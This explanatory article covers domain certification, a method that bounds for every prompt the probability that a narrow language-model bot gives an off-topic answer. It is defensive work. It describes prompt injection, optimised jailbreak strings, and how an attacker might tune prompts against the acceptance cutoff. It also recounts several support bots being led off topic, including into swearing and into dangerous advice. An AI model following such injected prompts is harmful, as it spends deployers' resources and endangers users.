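# Domain certification: guarantees that a language model stays on its intended topic

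## What it means to certify that a language model stays on topic

Domain certification is a technique for language models that do one narrow job, such as answering customers' questions for a company. It sets a proven upper limit on the probability that the system gives any particular off-topic answer, and the limit holds for every possible prompt, including hostile ones. Emde, Arvind and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) published the full paper under the same title at ICLR, another machine-learning conference. The limit applies separately to each exact wording of an off-topic answer, and extending it to off-topic answers as a group is harder than it looks.

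An internet provider might put a support bot on its website to explain bills, help customers restart a router and book engineers' visits. The bot should not write software or advise on medication. The provider can put these rules in an instruction to the model. Domain certification is for a provider that wants a provable upper limit on the probability that the bot gives an off-topic response.

### How a language model produces an answer

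A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text that are often a word or part of a word. Given the prompt and the answer so far, the model computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. Software then picks one token at random, in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the answer and runs the model again, until it picks a special token that marks the end. Because of this random picking, called sampling, the same question can produce differently worded answers.

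The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Write x for the prompt, y for the answer, and y₁, y₂ and so on for the answer's tokens. If l is the model's probability for a single next token and L its probability for the complete answer, then

L(y | x) = l(y₁ | x) × l(y₂ | x, y₁) × l(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

and so on to the last token. The vertical bar means "given". Suppose a customer of the internet provider complains of a slow connection, and the model gives the five tokens of "Restart the router." (three words, the full stop and the end marker) the probabilities 0.2, 0.9, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. These figures are invented for illustration. Their product is about 0.09, so the bot would give exactly this answer roughly once in eleven tries.

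The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks quickly as the answer gets longer. An answer of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a total probability of about 0.00003, even though every token is the expected one. A tiny probability for one exact string is therefore normal, even when it appears in a certificate. An ordinary model gives every token a probability above zero, so no string is impossible unless the sampling software cuts off the least likely tokens. Without such a cutoff, we can't guarantee that the model will never give an unwanted answer, but we can ask how improbable that answer is and after which prompts.

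The difficulty is that the probability of a response depends on the prompt. A working Python program may be an extremely unlikely reply to a question about a bill but a very likely reply to a cleverly worded request for one. A response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each of which depends on the prompt, so whoever writes the prompt can influence all of them.

### Why a narrow bot keeps its general abilities

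The internet provider would normally adapt a general model, here called the base model, rather than train one from scratch. The base model's developers have already trained it on large amounts of web text. One way to adapt it is fine-tuning, which means training it further on examples of the job. A cheaper way is to write a system prompt, a block of background instructions that customers do not see. Fast Company's *No, McDonald's AI bot didn't go rogue* gives the example of telling a model that it is a fast-food helper that discusses only menu items.

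Neither system prompts nor fine-tuning removes the model's general abilities. A system prompt is text placed before the customer's text, and the model computes its next-token probabilities from both, so a customer can write something that overrides the company's instructions. This is known as prompt injection. In CIO's *AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot* (2026), Nik Kale of the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, called a system prompt "a suggestion, not an enforcement mechanism". Fine-tuning changes the model itself, but Emde and colleagues cite many studies in which attackers recovered material that fine-tuning had only suppressed.

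Companies put up with this because the general model's broad command of language makes the bot good at understanding a customer who describes a broken router badly. A small model trained only on support conversations would have little off-topic material to leak, but when Emde and colleagues tested a model of that kind, it did the job much worse.

### What happens when a bot leaves its topic

Emde and colleagues begin with a user who wants free computing. Such a user can treat a support bot built on a capable base model as a general assistant that somebody else pays for. The clearest early case is from late 2023, when a software engineer asked the sales chatbot of a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California, for Python code and got it, as Upworthy's *Software engineer tricks a car dealership chatbot* recounts. The best-documented recent case is Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus. Users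 posted examples of it writing code for the Fibonacci sequence and giving a full recipe for spaghetti bolognese, and CIO reproduced the behaviour.

The evidence for other viral cases is weaker. An unnamed source told Fast Company that McDonald's had looked into posts showing its bot debugging software and found no evidence that this had happened. Chipotle told CIO that a similar post about its bot, Pepper, was "Photoshopped" and that Pepper does not use generative AI. But Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* later reported that developers had connected Pepper to a coding tool and that Chipotle then changed its product to stop them, which is hard to reconcile with what Chipotle told CIO.

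People also disagree about how much such use costs. Kale estimates that an ordinary support exchange takes 200 to 300 tokens and a modest programming request more than 2,000, which makes the request roughly ten times as expensive. On those figures, if one session in twenty were a freeloader's, freeloaders would use about a third of all tokens. That share of sessions is hypothetical, and nobody in CIO's article offers a measured one. Justin St-Maurice of Info-Tech Research Group doubts that many people would bother, since general assistants offer free accounts. Nader Henein of Gartner expects little damage, because most large companies pay a flat rate or run their own models. More organised abuse could change that estimate. According to Hackaday's *Cheap AI Token Resellers* (2026), fraudsters who resell cheap access to AI models also route their customers' traffic through badly built support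 bots.

A chatbot can embarrass a company with far less traffic than this, since one screenshot is enough. The Information's *Corporate Chatbots Gone Wild* reported that Sierra, which supplies support bots, apologised to the clothing retailer Gap after someone got Gap's bot to answer questions about sex toys and Nazi Germany. EMARKETER's *Gap's AI chatbot slip-up spotlights rising brand safety concerns* adds that users managed this soon after the launch. In January 2024, a customer of the British delivery firm DPD who could not find out where his parcel was asked its chatbot to write a poem criticising the company and then to swear, and it did both. DPD switched the bot off soon after, according to The Conversation's *Woolworths' AI agent rambled about its 'mother'*.

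Some off-topic answers endanger the person who gets them. In 2023, an AI meal planner from the New Zealand supermarket chain Pak'nSave suggested toxic recipes when users entered toxic ingredients. Emde and colleagues use this case to motivate their work. Fast Company reports that Rufus declined to help a researcher find a basic item of clothing and then listed places to obtain dangerous chemicals. A reporter for The Information asked the website bot of AutoRabit, a firm that helps developers manage application code, about psilocybin mushrooms, and the bot recommended a smaller dose for first-time users. The published account mentions no trick, so a bot can apparently leave its topic without an attacker.

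Domain certification targets off-topic answers, such as the Python code and the mushrooms. Several famous chatbot failures that the press usually reports alongside these are of a different kind. The Watsonville bot also agreed to sell a $76,000 car for one dollar, but selling cars was its topic. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot falsely told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement refund after buying his ticket, and a tribunal later held the airline responsible. That answer was also on topic. The Australian supermarket Woolworths had a bot that talked about its "mother", but those words seem to have come from an old pre-written script rather than from the language model. Domain certification doesn't prevent wrong answers about fares or prices, so our internet provider's bot could be certified and still quote the wrong cancellation fee.

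### Tests and certificates

Before launch, the provider's engineers might test the bot in 10,000 conversations, some of them using known tricks, and find that it never leaves its topic. If the 10,000 prompts are a fair random sample of what customers will type, a standard statistical rule of thumb puts the failure rate below about 3 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. This estimate is useful for ordinary customers, but very little can be concluded from it about an attacker, who does not choose prompts at random and needs only one that works.

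Testing a model on every possible prompt is infeasible. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ different prompts of 20 tokens, and real prompts can be much longer. Attackers also have efficient ways to search for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its restrictions. Some methods use numerical optimisation, adjusting a string of characters until the unwanted answer becomes likely. The resulting strings can look like gibberish that no tester would think to type. Emde and colleagues stress that certain strings work when attached to almost any request, so once one person finds such a string, anyone can use it.

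Defenders respond with more training and with filters on inputs and outputs. These measures help, but the evidence for them, like the 10,000 conversations, always covers only the attacks that somebody tried. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (2025), the project page by Emde, Paren and colleagues, describes the result as a game of cat and mouse between attack and defence. Natasha Jaques, who researches AI at the University of Washington, made a similar complaint in KIRO 7's *A customer service bot said it filed this man’s help ticket*, about a support bot that had invented a case number. She called the available fixes "ad hoc patches" on a system without safety guarantees.

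A certificate is a mathematical statement, together with a proof, that the probability of the model giving a particular answer is at most a stated bound for every possible prompt. Those prompts include gibberish strings and jailbreaks that nobody has invented yet. No new attack can refute the statement, because the proof doesn't rely on a list of attacks.

The proof can cover 10⁹⁴ prompts without trying them because it relies on a score that the prompt cannot affect. Each time the base model proposes an answer, a second, much smaller model scores that answer without receiving the prompt. The system returns the answer only if the two models' probabilities for it are close enough. The second model gives a particular answer the same score whatever the attacker types, and this score limits the probability that the system will return that answer. The certificate therefore applies to the two models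 and the acceptance rule together. For an ordinary language model on its own, Emde and colleagues know of no limit better than a probability of 1, which rules out nothing.

As that last case shows, a certified limit can be worthless if it is too high, so the size of the limit matters more than the existence of a certificate. The deployer also decides which answers count as off-topic, and a careless list produces a certificate that covers the wrong answers.

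The deployer computes a domain certificate from the two models and a few settings, and anyone with the same materials can check the calculation. No authority issues the certificate, and no inspection is involved. Emde and colleagues point to laws that call for audits of machine-learning systems, and they expect certificates to help in judging worst-case risk. A certificate might well serve as evidence in an audit, but it would not replace the audit.

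### Where the idea comes from

Computer vision researchers first used "certification" in this sense, typically to mean a proof that no change to an image below a stated size can alter the label a classifier gives it. Attempts to apply the idea to text had mostly dealt with classification or covered only inputs close to a given one, such as every prompt that differs from a known prompt by a few substituted tokens. Proofs of the latter kind are of limited use to the internet provider, whose attackers can write entirely new prompts. Emde and colleagues instead seek a limit that holds for all inputs. This is feasible because they require less of the outputs. They want to keep certain answers improbable and do not try to prove that the remaining answers are good.

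Emde and colleagues compare two models and discard a proposed answer when the two disagree too much. They took both ideas from Vyas and colleagues, who worked in 2023 on keeping generative models from reproducing copyrighted works. Avoiding copyrighted text and staying on topic are similar problems because both involve strings that one model would readily produce and a suitably restricted model would not.

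As motivation, the project page quotes a question the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio posed in 2024, whether one could design powerful AI systems that are provably unlikely to take a harmful action. Domain certification addresses a much smaller question, whether a model stays on topic. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that their method can probably "shush" a model but not align it, that is, give it good aims. The workshop paper's example is a chatbot that advises citizens of Atlantis on tax for their government, and the conference paper's is a health-advice bot for Britain's National Health Service. The experiments used Shakespeare's plays, news about computer science and medical questions. None of these involves customer support, so the internet provider would have to establish its own numbers.

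## Specifying the domain, the forbidden set and the tolerated risk

Before anyone can compute a certificate, the internet provider has to decide which answers its bot should be able to give, which answers it wants protection against (the forbidden set), and how often it could tolerate a forbidden answer. These decisions are inputs to the proof, so no later step will reveal a gap in the forbidden set.

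### Three kinds of output

Emde and colleagues divide all possible strings of tokens into three parts. The target domain, T, holds the outputs that the deployer wants. The forbidden set, F, holds off-topic outputs that carry some risk. The rest is off-topic but harmless, and most of it is gibberish. The certificate covers only F.

Emde and colleagues expect most deployers to find it fairly natural to decide what belongs in the domain T. Deciding which off-topic strings belong in the forbidden set F is harder. For each string, they suggest asking whether an adversary would have a reason to want it and whether it could harm users, the deployer or anyone else. A yes to either question is a reason to put the string in F. If both answers are no, it can stay in the remainder. They offer these questions as guidance, not as universal rules.

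They apply the questions to a medical bot. The output "The sky is blue. The sky is blue. The sky is blue." is off-topic, but nobody has much reason to want it and it hurts no one, so it can stay in the remainder. A string that begins with an easy recipe for tax fraud goes into F because people have reason to want it and it could do harm. A love poem also seems harmless, but users often ask language models for poems and the deployer pays for the computing behind each one, so the deployer might reasonably forbid poems as well.

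The sky example is less clear-cut if cost counts as harm. Three sentences cost the provider almost nothing, but someone who wanted to run up its bill could do so with thousands of them. A provider worried about this can cap the length of answers, which is much easier than certifying that the model won't produce long-winded nonsense.

### Sorting the support bot's answers

The same two questions give quick results for most of what the internet provider's bot might produce, and slower ones for the rest.

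| Possible output | Would someone want it? | Could it do harm? | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to reset the router | Yes, customers | No | T |
| A Python program for someone's homework | Yes | Yes, the provider pays for it | F |
| A dose of a painkiller | Yes | Yes, to the customer | F |
| A poem mocking the provider | Yes | Yes, to its reputation | F |
| A random string of syllables | No | No | Remainder |
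| A named rival's prices | Yes | Perhaps | The provider's choice |
| An opinion on whether a customer would win in court | Yes | Yes, to both sides | F |
| The number of a crisis line | Yes, someone in distress | No | T |

A customer thinking of leaving may well ask what a rival charges. The provider could let the bot answer, or it could decide that out-of-date prices are a legal risk and put such answers in F. But it cannot forbid the sentence "The 100-megabit package costs £28 a month", because that might also be the right answer to a question about its own prices. T and F contain answers without their questions, so a string belongs to the same set whatever the customer asked. A rule about rivals' prices can therefore cover only answers that name the rival or otherwise identify it.

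Legal questions are hard to classify because some are also ordinary support questions, such as "Can I cancel if my connection is slower than you promised?" An answer that sets out the contract's terms on slow connections belongs in T, and a forecast of how a judge would rule belongs in F. The provider has to decide where to put sentences that fall in between, such as "You may be entitled to compensation". It could, for instance, allow the bot to restate the contract and the published complaints procedure but forbid any statement about the likely outcome of a dispute. Two employees who use such a rule to sort the same hundred answers should mostly agree. If they don't, the rule needs more work before anyone builds a dataset with it.

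The table includes the crisis line because T has to cover more than answers about broadband. It also has to include greetings, apologies, polite refusals and whatever the provider wants the bot to tell someone in danger. These are easy to forget because they don't seem like topics.

### The atomic certificate and the domain certificate

Emde and colleagues define the guarantee in two steps, starting with a single string. Let M be the certified system, x a prompt and y one exact answer, so that M(y | x) is the probability that the system returns y when someone types x. The system has an atomic certificate ε_y for the string y if

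M(y | x) ≤ ε_y for every prompt x.

For any prompt, the system returns exactly y with probability at most ε_y. Emde and colleagues take ε_y to be the smallest limit they can prove. They want these limits to be very low for strings in F and high for strings in T, since a very low limit on a good answer would prevent the bot from giving it.

A domain certificate extends this to the forbidden set. The system has a domain certificate ε with respect to F if

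M(y | x) ≤ ε for every prompt x and every string y in F.

The bound holds for every prompt, so it covers the worst case. If ε is one in a million, even the most effective prompt has at most a one-in-a-million chance of producing a given forbidden string each time the model samples an answer. ε is therefore not the fraction of prompts that work. An attacker who found the most effective prompt and sent it repeatedly would get that string at most once per million attempts, on average.

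"Every string y in F" means each string taken separately. "Take two tablets every six hours" and "Take two tablets every 6 hours" are different strings, and each has its own limit. If F contained only three strings, with atomic limits of 10⁻¹², 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ and 2 × 10⁻⁹, the domain certificate would be the largest of these, 2 × 10⁻⁹. The probability that the system returns any of the three could be as high as the sum of the limits, which here is barely larger. With many strings the sum can be far larger than ε, and for a set as big as the real F it can be useless as a bound even when every limit is tiny.

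Because ε is the largest of the atomic limits, a single string can determine it, so the provider has a practical reason to keep nonsense out of F. In an experiment on old newsgroup posts, Emde and colleagues found that random-looking sequences and endless repetitions of phrases such as "Nanaimo British Columbia" had the highest probabilities under both the base model and the guide model. Nobody would attack a bot to obtain such a string, but one could have set ε for the whole dataset. In place of the maximum for this dataset, they therefore report the 99.99th percentile, which ignores the most extreme one in 10,000 strings. That seems fair when the ignored strings are junk, but a deployer that did the same would need to check them, since they could include a dangerous answer with a high limit.

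### Why a sample stands in for the forbidden set

The provider cannot list every string in F, just as it cannot test every prompt, because there are too many strings even without the gibberish. A piece of medical advice with two acceptable wordings at each of 30 places has about a billion versions. F also has no precise description. No program can decide for every string whether it counts as legal advice, and people would disagree about some of them.

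Emde and colleagues therefore compute the domain certificate for a finite dataset of off-topic responses, D_F. The result is exact for the strings in D_F but approximate for F as a whole, just as a test set approximates the data a model will receive in use.

D_F determines which strings go into the calculation of ε, and so whether ε reflects the answers that the provider fears. The running system never checks answers against D_F, and it applies the same acceptance rule to every string, including those nobody has collected. The deployer can also calculate an atomic limit for any string at any time.

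### From a tolerated risk to a value of ε

Emde and colleagues expect a deployer to set ε first, based on the harm it fears, and then check how well the bot performs at that level. For example, they recommend an ε of about 10⁻⁹ for a system that handles 10 requests a second and whose deployer could tolerate one output from D_F a year.

A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so the system handles about 316 million requests a year. One event a year is therefore a probability of about 3.2 × 10⁻⁹ per request. Rounding this down to a power of ten gives the recommended 10⁻⁹, or about one event in three years.

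The 3.2 × 10⁻⁹ in this example is the permitted probability of returning any string in D_F, while ε limits the probability of each string separately. The two are the same only if D_F contains one string. If it contains 10,000, each with a limit of 3.2 × 10⁻⁹, the probability of returning any of them could be as high as 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ per request, which at this traffic is 10,000 events a year, or 27 a day. To guarantee no more than one a year on average, the deployer has to divide by the number of strings, a step Emde and colleagues leave out, and set ε to about 3.2 × 10⁻¹³, which is 10,000 times stricter.

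Dividing the limit equally among the strings is safe but stricter than necessary. D_F is a finite list, so the deployer can add up the atomic limits and compare the total with 3.2 × 10⁻⁹. If one string had a limit of 10⁻⁹ and the other 9,999 had limits of 10⁻¹³, the total would be just under 2 × 10⁻⁹. The list would meet the yearly target even though its ε, 10⁻⁹, is far above the equal share of 3.2 × 10⁻¹³.

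"Once a year" is also an average. If requests are independent, the chance of at least one event in a given year at that rate is about 63%. A provider that wants to keep this chance to at most 1% has to lower both bounds by another factor of 100, to 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹ per request, or 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ for each of 10,000 strings.

The internet provider's bot would probably have less traffic. If it gives 10,000 answers a day (an invented figure), one event a year is a probability of about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per answer, or about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ for each string on a list of 10,000. But an attacker with a script can send far more requests than ordinary customers, so the provider should base the calculation on the most requests its service will accept, or limit how many one user can send.

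These numbers cover only the strings in D_F. Adding strings to D_F makes the target for each string stricter, but it doesn't make the bot riskier, because the longer list only includes more of the existing risk in the sum. A provider with a short D_F will find its target easy to meet because the list leaves out some of the bot's risk.

The provider can set a different ε for each kind of forbidden output, because the definition lets F be any set of strings. For example, it might tolerate one off-topic poem a month but want wrong drug doses to appear less than once a century. It can then define two forbidden sets, each with its own ε.

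### Collecting the two datasets

The deployer also needs a sample of T, written D_T, mainly to train the guide model. For their medical bot, Emde and colleagues took about 200,000 question-and-answer pairs from PubMedQA, a dataset of questions about biomedical research. They took D_F from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, after removing its medical categories. The removed categories include asthma and antibiotics, but also less obviously medical ones such as the Black Death, chloroplasts and *On the Origin of Species*.

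The D_F for the bot restricted to Shakespeare's plays includes film reviews, which look nothing like Shakespeare, and an old Bible text, which was added because its language is close to his. The internet provider would also benefit from adding text that resembles its own domain. Answers from a bank's helpdesk or a laptop repair shop share the tone and much of the vocabulary of broadband support, so they test the system harder than encyclopedia facts do.

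On-topic data is usually the scarcer of the two. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLM Domain Certification with Pretrained Guide Models*, point out that good medical answers take expertise to collect, while off-topic ones only have to be about something else. To imitate a deployer with little data, they used just 20,000 of the PubMedQA pairs. They then collected roughly as many off-topic answers from three places:

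- 5,800 from SQuAD
- 6,800 from ShareGPT, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT
- 6,800 that a larger model from the same family as their base model had written

They included the last group because it resembles what the base model would write if it went off topic. They saw little need for garbled text, since the system only evaluates answers from a fluent language model. Their method uses D_F, the off-topic sample, both to train the guide model and to test it.

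An established provider has years of transcripts, but human agents wrote the replies, and a language model phrases things differently. It would make sense to have the base model answer the old questions and have staff check the results. A new service has no transcripts. Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024) address this case in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, where they build a detector for off-topic prompts that can be ready before launch. They first describe what the system is for, what would count as misuse and which cases are borderline, such as very short or multilingual prompts. They then give this description to a language model, which writes examples of on-topic and off-topic prompts. They varied the subject, length and style, and added random seed words to avoid repetition. They produced more than two million examples, though they mostly worked with about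 17,000.

The internet provider could use this method with one extra step. Chua and colleagues label prompts, but domain certification needs answers, so the provider would have to run the generated prompts through the base model and keep its answers. Someone should read them, because the base model will decline some of the off-topic requests, and a refusal such as "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" belongs in T.

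Chua and colleagues acknowledge that artificial examples can also reflect the tendencies of the model that wrote them, and that real users may behave differently. One of their two detectors caught 99% of the off-topic prompts in held-out data from the same generator, but only 68% of the hostile prompts in JailbreakBench, a public collection of harmful requests. They recommend retraining once real user data arrives. They add that "off-topic" loses its meaning if the scope is as open as "chat about anything", in which case a certificate does too.

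### Mistakes that show up later

D_F can include acceptable answers by mistake. For example, SQuAD contains the reply "10 million people every year", which answers a question about geography but could also describe how common a disease is. Emde and colleagues removed such cases and focused on answers of at least 10 tokens, arguing that modern models are wordy anyway. When Zhang and colleagues applied the same length rule and removed medical topics, SQuAD shrank from 98,200 entries to 5,800. The length rule is sensible for a medical bot, but a support bot may often give short replies such as "Yes, until Tuesday", and a D_F without short strings provides no evidence about short forbidden answers.

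Topic filters also miss some of the text they are meant to remove. Zhang and colleagues removed medical entries from their synthetic data with a model trained by Emde and colleagues, and they warn that some probably remain. The internet provider would have the same problem with general chat data, which includes many questions about slow wifi. If answers to those questions stay in D_F, they raise ε, because the system rightly gives them high limits. If the provider also trains the guide model on D_F, the model learns to give good support answers low scores.

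Formatting can also make a system look better than it is. The newsgroup posts had headers, footers and odd characters that revealed their source, and the Shakespeare text had characters' names in capitals. A guide model can tell such texts apart from these features alone, so Emde and colleagues removed them, using another language model to clean up the newsgroup posts. Similarly, if every answer in the provider's D_T opens with "Thanks for contacting us" and none in D_F does, the two sets will separate well in testing, but an attacker might get Python code accepted by asking for a friendly greeting at the top.

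Length causes a similar confusion, because longer strings have lower probabilities. In the medical experiment, the off-topic answers were much shorter than the on-topic ones, so the limits on them looked weaker than they were for text of similar length. When Emde and colleagues resampled both sets to the same mix of lengths, between 15 and 38 tokens, the gap between on-topic and off-topic limits grew. If a provider's forbidden examples were long, its limits would look stronger than they should.

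If D_F is too easy, the certificate may not carry over to real conversations. With SQuAD as D_F, Emde and colleagues reached an ε of 10⁻⁵ while refusing 15% of good medical answers. Zhang and colleagues tested the same method, called VALID, on 1,000 non-medical conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real exchanges with chatbots. VALID had to refuse more than half of the good answers even to get ε below 1. The two tests may differ in other ways, so the choice of D_F may not explain the whole gap, but ε depends on the worst string in D_F, and real conversations are varied enough to include some bad ones.

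D_T can be too narrow. Emde and colleagues trained their guide model on research questions and later tested the system on medical and scientific questions from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions. At an ε of 10⁻¹⁰, the system scored 47.7% on research questions but only 14.1% on exam questions, many of which it refused because their answers looked unlike the guide model's training data. The researchers believe training on exam-style answers would help, but they did not test this. Similarly, a support bot whose D_T came mostly from the billing department could refuse questions about how a router works.

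Other failures occur because nobody clearly defined what counts as on-topic. Zhang and colleagues had a model write 100 maths problems disguised as medical stories, such as dosage calculations set in a clinic, and counted them all as off-topic. VALID let 14 through, at a setting that also refused 17% of genuine medical answers. Whether those 14 were mistakes depends on the deployer, since a hospital may well want its bot to calculate doses. The internet provider will face the same question when a customer asks for a short script to log how often the router drops its connection, and it should decide before it starts sorting examples.

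A provider that trains its guide model on D_F should not compute ε from the same strings, because the model has already learned to give them a low score. Zhang and colleagues used separate data for training, choosing settings and testing. They also tested on conversations from sources not used in training, which is the more informative check for a public-facing bot.

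## Building the certified system: the VALID algorithm and its proof

The internet provider now has two datasets and a target for ε, and it needs a system that meets the target. Emde and colleagues build one from a base model and a guide model, using an algorithm called VALID (Verified Adversarial LLM Output via Iterative Dismissal). The algorithm takes a few lines of code, and the proof is hardly longer. Most of the possible mistakes are in the settings of the software that samples from the base model.

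### The ideal generator and its substitute

Suppose a text generator, Ω, took no prompt and produced only things that a support bot might properly say, common ones more often than rare ones. It would give every string in the forbidden set a probability of exactly zero. Nobody can build Ω, because that would take an exact description of the forbidden set. But if no prompt could make the bot many times more likely than Ω to produce any string, the bot could never produce a forbidden one.

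Emde and colleagues measure "much likelier" with the Rényi divergence of order infinity. To compare two probability distributions P and Q, take the ratio P(y)/Q(y) for every string y, find the largest ratio, and take its base-2 logarithm:

Δ∞(P ‖ Q) = log₂ max P(y)/Q(y)

(Strictly, the definition uses the supremum, since an infinite set of ratios may have no largest member.) They then ask that the divergence of the bot's answers from Ω be at most k for every prompt. No single ratio can exceed the largest one, so L(y | x)/Ω(y) ≤ 2^k, and therefore

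L(y | x) ≤ 2^k × Ω(y) for every prompt x.

If k is 3, no prompt can make any string more than eight times as likely as it is under Ω. Ω(y) is zero for a forbidden string, so no prompt can raise that string's probability above zero.

The divergence uses the largest ratio because an average could hide a serious failure. For example, a bot might match a reference generator almost perfectly but have a 1% chance of giving one forbidden string to which the reference gives a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰⁰. The average log ratio over the bot's answers is about 5 bits, which looks harmless, but the largest log ratio is about 493 bits.

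An ordinary language model cannot meet the requirement, since it gives every string some probability and a positive number divided by zero is infinite. Emde and colleagues therefore replace Ω with a guide model, G, which is a language model trained only on on-topic text. G gives forbidden strings small but nonzero probabilities, so the resulting limits are also small but nonzero. The base model need not itself stay close to G, because the system discards any answer whose probabilities under the two models are too far apart.

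Like Ω, the guide model doesn't use the prompt, so an attacker can't use it to change the score of a given response. Leaving out the prompt also loses some useful information, because "once a year" may be a good answer to one question and a bad answer to another.

### The algorithm

When a customer sends a prompt x, the certified system does the following.

1. The base model draws an answer y at random, in the usual way.
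2. The software counts the answer's tokens, N, and adds up the logarithms of their probabilities, which gives log₂ L(y | x).
3. The guide model scores the same tokens without the prompt, which gives log₂ G(y).
4. If log₂ L(y | x) − log₂ G(y) ≤ kN, the system returns y.
5. Otherwise it discards y and goes back to the first step. After T_max discarded answers it stops and returns a fixed message such as "Abstained".

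The left side of the test is the log ratio of the two probabilities, and k is the largest log ratio per token, in bits, that the provider will accept. Rejection sampling means drawing from one distribution and discarding some of the results.

Customers only see text written by the base model, so the system can answer well even with a small and fairly weak guide model. The guide also takes little compute to run. It can score a finished answer in a single pass, while the base model has to generate that answer one token at a time. In the medical experiment, the guide had 184 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and the base model had 8 billion, about 43 times as many.

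The test needs the complete answer, so the system cannot show the customer each word as the base model produces it, as many chatbots do. If it displayed a draft and then withdrew it, an attacker would already have seen the answer he wanted.

### The proof

The claim is that, for every prompt x and every string y of N tokens,

M(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) × T_max × G(y).

To prove it, pick any prompt and any string and keep them fixed.

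1. The system can return y on the first try, or the second, and so on up to T_max. It stops as soon as it returns something, so these events exclude one another and their probabilities add up to M(y | x).
2. For the system to return y on a particular try, it must have rejected every earlier draft, the base model must then draw y, and y must pass the test. The probability for that try is the product of these three factors.
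3. Each try starts afresh from the same prompt, so the base model draws y with probability L(y | x) every time.
4. Chance plays no part in the test. For this prompt and this string the log ratio is one fixed number, so y either always passes or always fails.
5. If y always fails, M(y | x) is zero and the claim is true.
6. If y always passes, then log₂ L(y | x) − log₂ G(y) ≤ kN. Rearranged, this gives L(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) × G(y).
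7. The probability of having rejected all the earlier drafts is at most 1. Replacing it by 1 can only make the total larger, so each try contributes at most L(y | x), and all of them together at most T_max × L(y | x).
8. Putting the last two lines together gives M(y | x) ≤ T_max × 2^(kN) × G(y), which is the claim.

The right-hand side does not depend on the prompt x, which we chose arbitrarily, so the limit holds for all prompts. The right-hand side is the atomic certificate for y, and its largest value over the strings in D_F is the domain certificate.

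The limit would no longer exclude anything if the guide model received the prompt. Each line of the proof would still be true with G(y | x) in place of G(y), but the limit would depend on what the attacker typed. An attacker could write "Repeat after me" and add a forbidden string. Two models that follow instructions would both give that string a probability near 1, so their ratio would be near 1 and the string would pass.

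The proof requires very little else. It makes no assumption about how good either model is, so a badly trained guide produces limits that are correct but useless. The limit also holds against an attacker who has copies of both models and knows k. The provider can add another filter, such as one for swear words, without redoing the calculation, because any string the filter rejects has a probability of zero and line 7 already allows for any number of earlier rejections.

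### Why a stronger attack defeats itself

Emde and colleagues illustrate the rule's effect with three prompts and the sentence "The cow drinks milk", which we can treat as forbidden. One prompt asks what a cow drinks, another asks which animal drinks milk, and the third tells the model to repeat the sentence. The guide model gives the sentence the same score each time, so the cutoff is also the same. This cutoff, 2^(kN) × G(y), is the highest base-model probability at which the sentence can pass. Suppose it is 0.001. The probabilities here are invented, but their order follows the paper's example.

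| Prompt | Base model's probability for the sentence | Test | Probability that the system returns it on one try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the sentence | 0.9 | Fails | 0 |
| What does a cow drink? | 0.01 | Fails | 0 |
| Which animal drinks milk? | 0.0002 | Passes | 0.0002 |

Telling the model to repeat the sentence is by far the best attack on the base model alone, but it never works on the certified system. If the certified system rejects the sentence after the plain question about cows, it also rejects it after any prompt that makes the base model more likely to write it. To get the sentence accepted, the attacker has to find a prompt that makes the base model *less* likely to write it, and the base model then has to write it anyway.

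With one try, the best possible attack is a prompt that brings the string's probability as close as possible to the cutoff without crossing it. Emde and colleagues argue that finding this prompt is harder than finding an ordinary jailbreak. The usual methods only have to raise a probability, but this search also has to stop at a cutoff that applies to the whole string and can't be split into a separate target for each token. The attacker probably has no copy of the guide model, so he doesn't know the cutoff and learns only whether a draft passed. Emde and colleagues argue this rather than test it against real attackers, but the certificate doesn't depend on it, because even an attacker who found the best prompt would get the string only as often as the limit allows.

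The sharp drop to zero comes from this particular rule, not from the bound. Emde and colleagues mention that a randomized rule could give the same limits, and they suggest it might sort answers better. One such rule would accept a draft above the cutoff with probability 2^(kN) × G(y)/L(y | x). On a single try, the order to repeat the sentence would then succeed with probability 0.9 × 0.001/0.9 = 0.001, exactly the limit. An attacker would no longer have to aim carefully, but a good answer slightly above the cutoff would sometimes be accepted.

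### Why the threshold grows with the length of the answer

The test compares the log ratio with kN rather than a fixed number because each model's probability for an answer is a product over its tokens. If the base model gives every token c times the probability that the guide gives it, the ratio for an N-token answer is c^N, and its logarithm is N × log₂ c. The gap therefore widens with every token, even when the answer is on topic.

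In Emde and colleagues' example, the base model gives every token a probability of 0.1. The guide gives 0.05 to each token of an on-topic text and 0.01 to each token of an off-topic text. The log ratio therefore grows by 1 bit per token on topic and by about 3.3 bits per token off topic. With a fixed threshold of 10 bits, the system would refuse every on-topic answer longer than ten tokens and accept off-topic answers of up to three. With a threshold of 2 bits per token, it would sort texts of every length correctly. Emde and colleagues found the same pattern in the base model's answers in the medical experiment. The log ratios rose with length, and once they divided the ratios by length, a simple cutoff could separate on-topic from off-topic answers.

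They suggest that a more complicated function of length might do even better. The proof would allow this, because line 6 works for any threshold that depends only on the answer, with that threshold replacing kN in the exponent.

The growing threshold has a price, because the factor 2^(kN) in the limit grows as well. To see which way the limit moves, it helps to express probabilities as surprise, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of a token's probability. A token with a probability of 1/2 has a surprise of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/8 has a surprise of 3 bits. If s is the average surprise of an answer's tokens under the guide model, then G(y) = 2^(−sN), and the limit becomes

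T_max × 2^(−(s − k)N).

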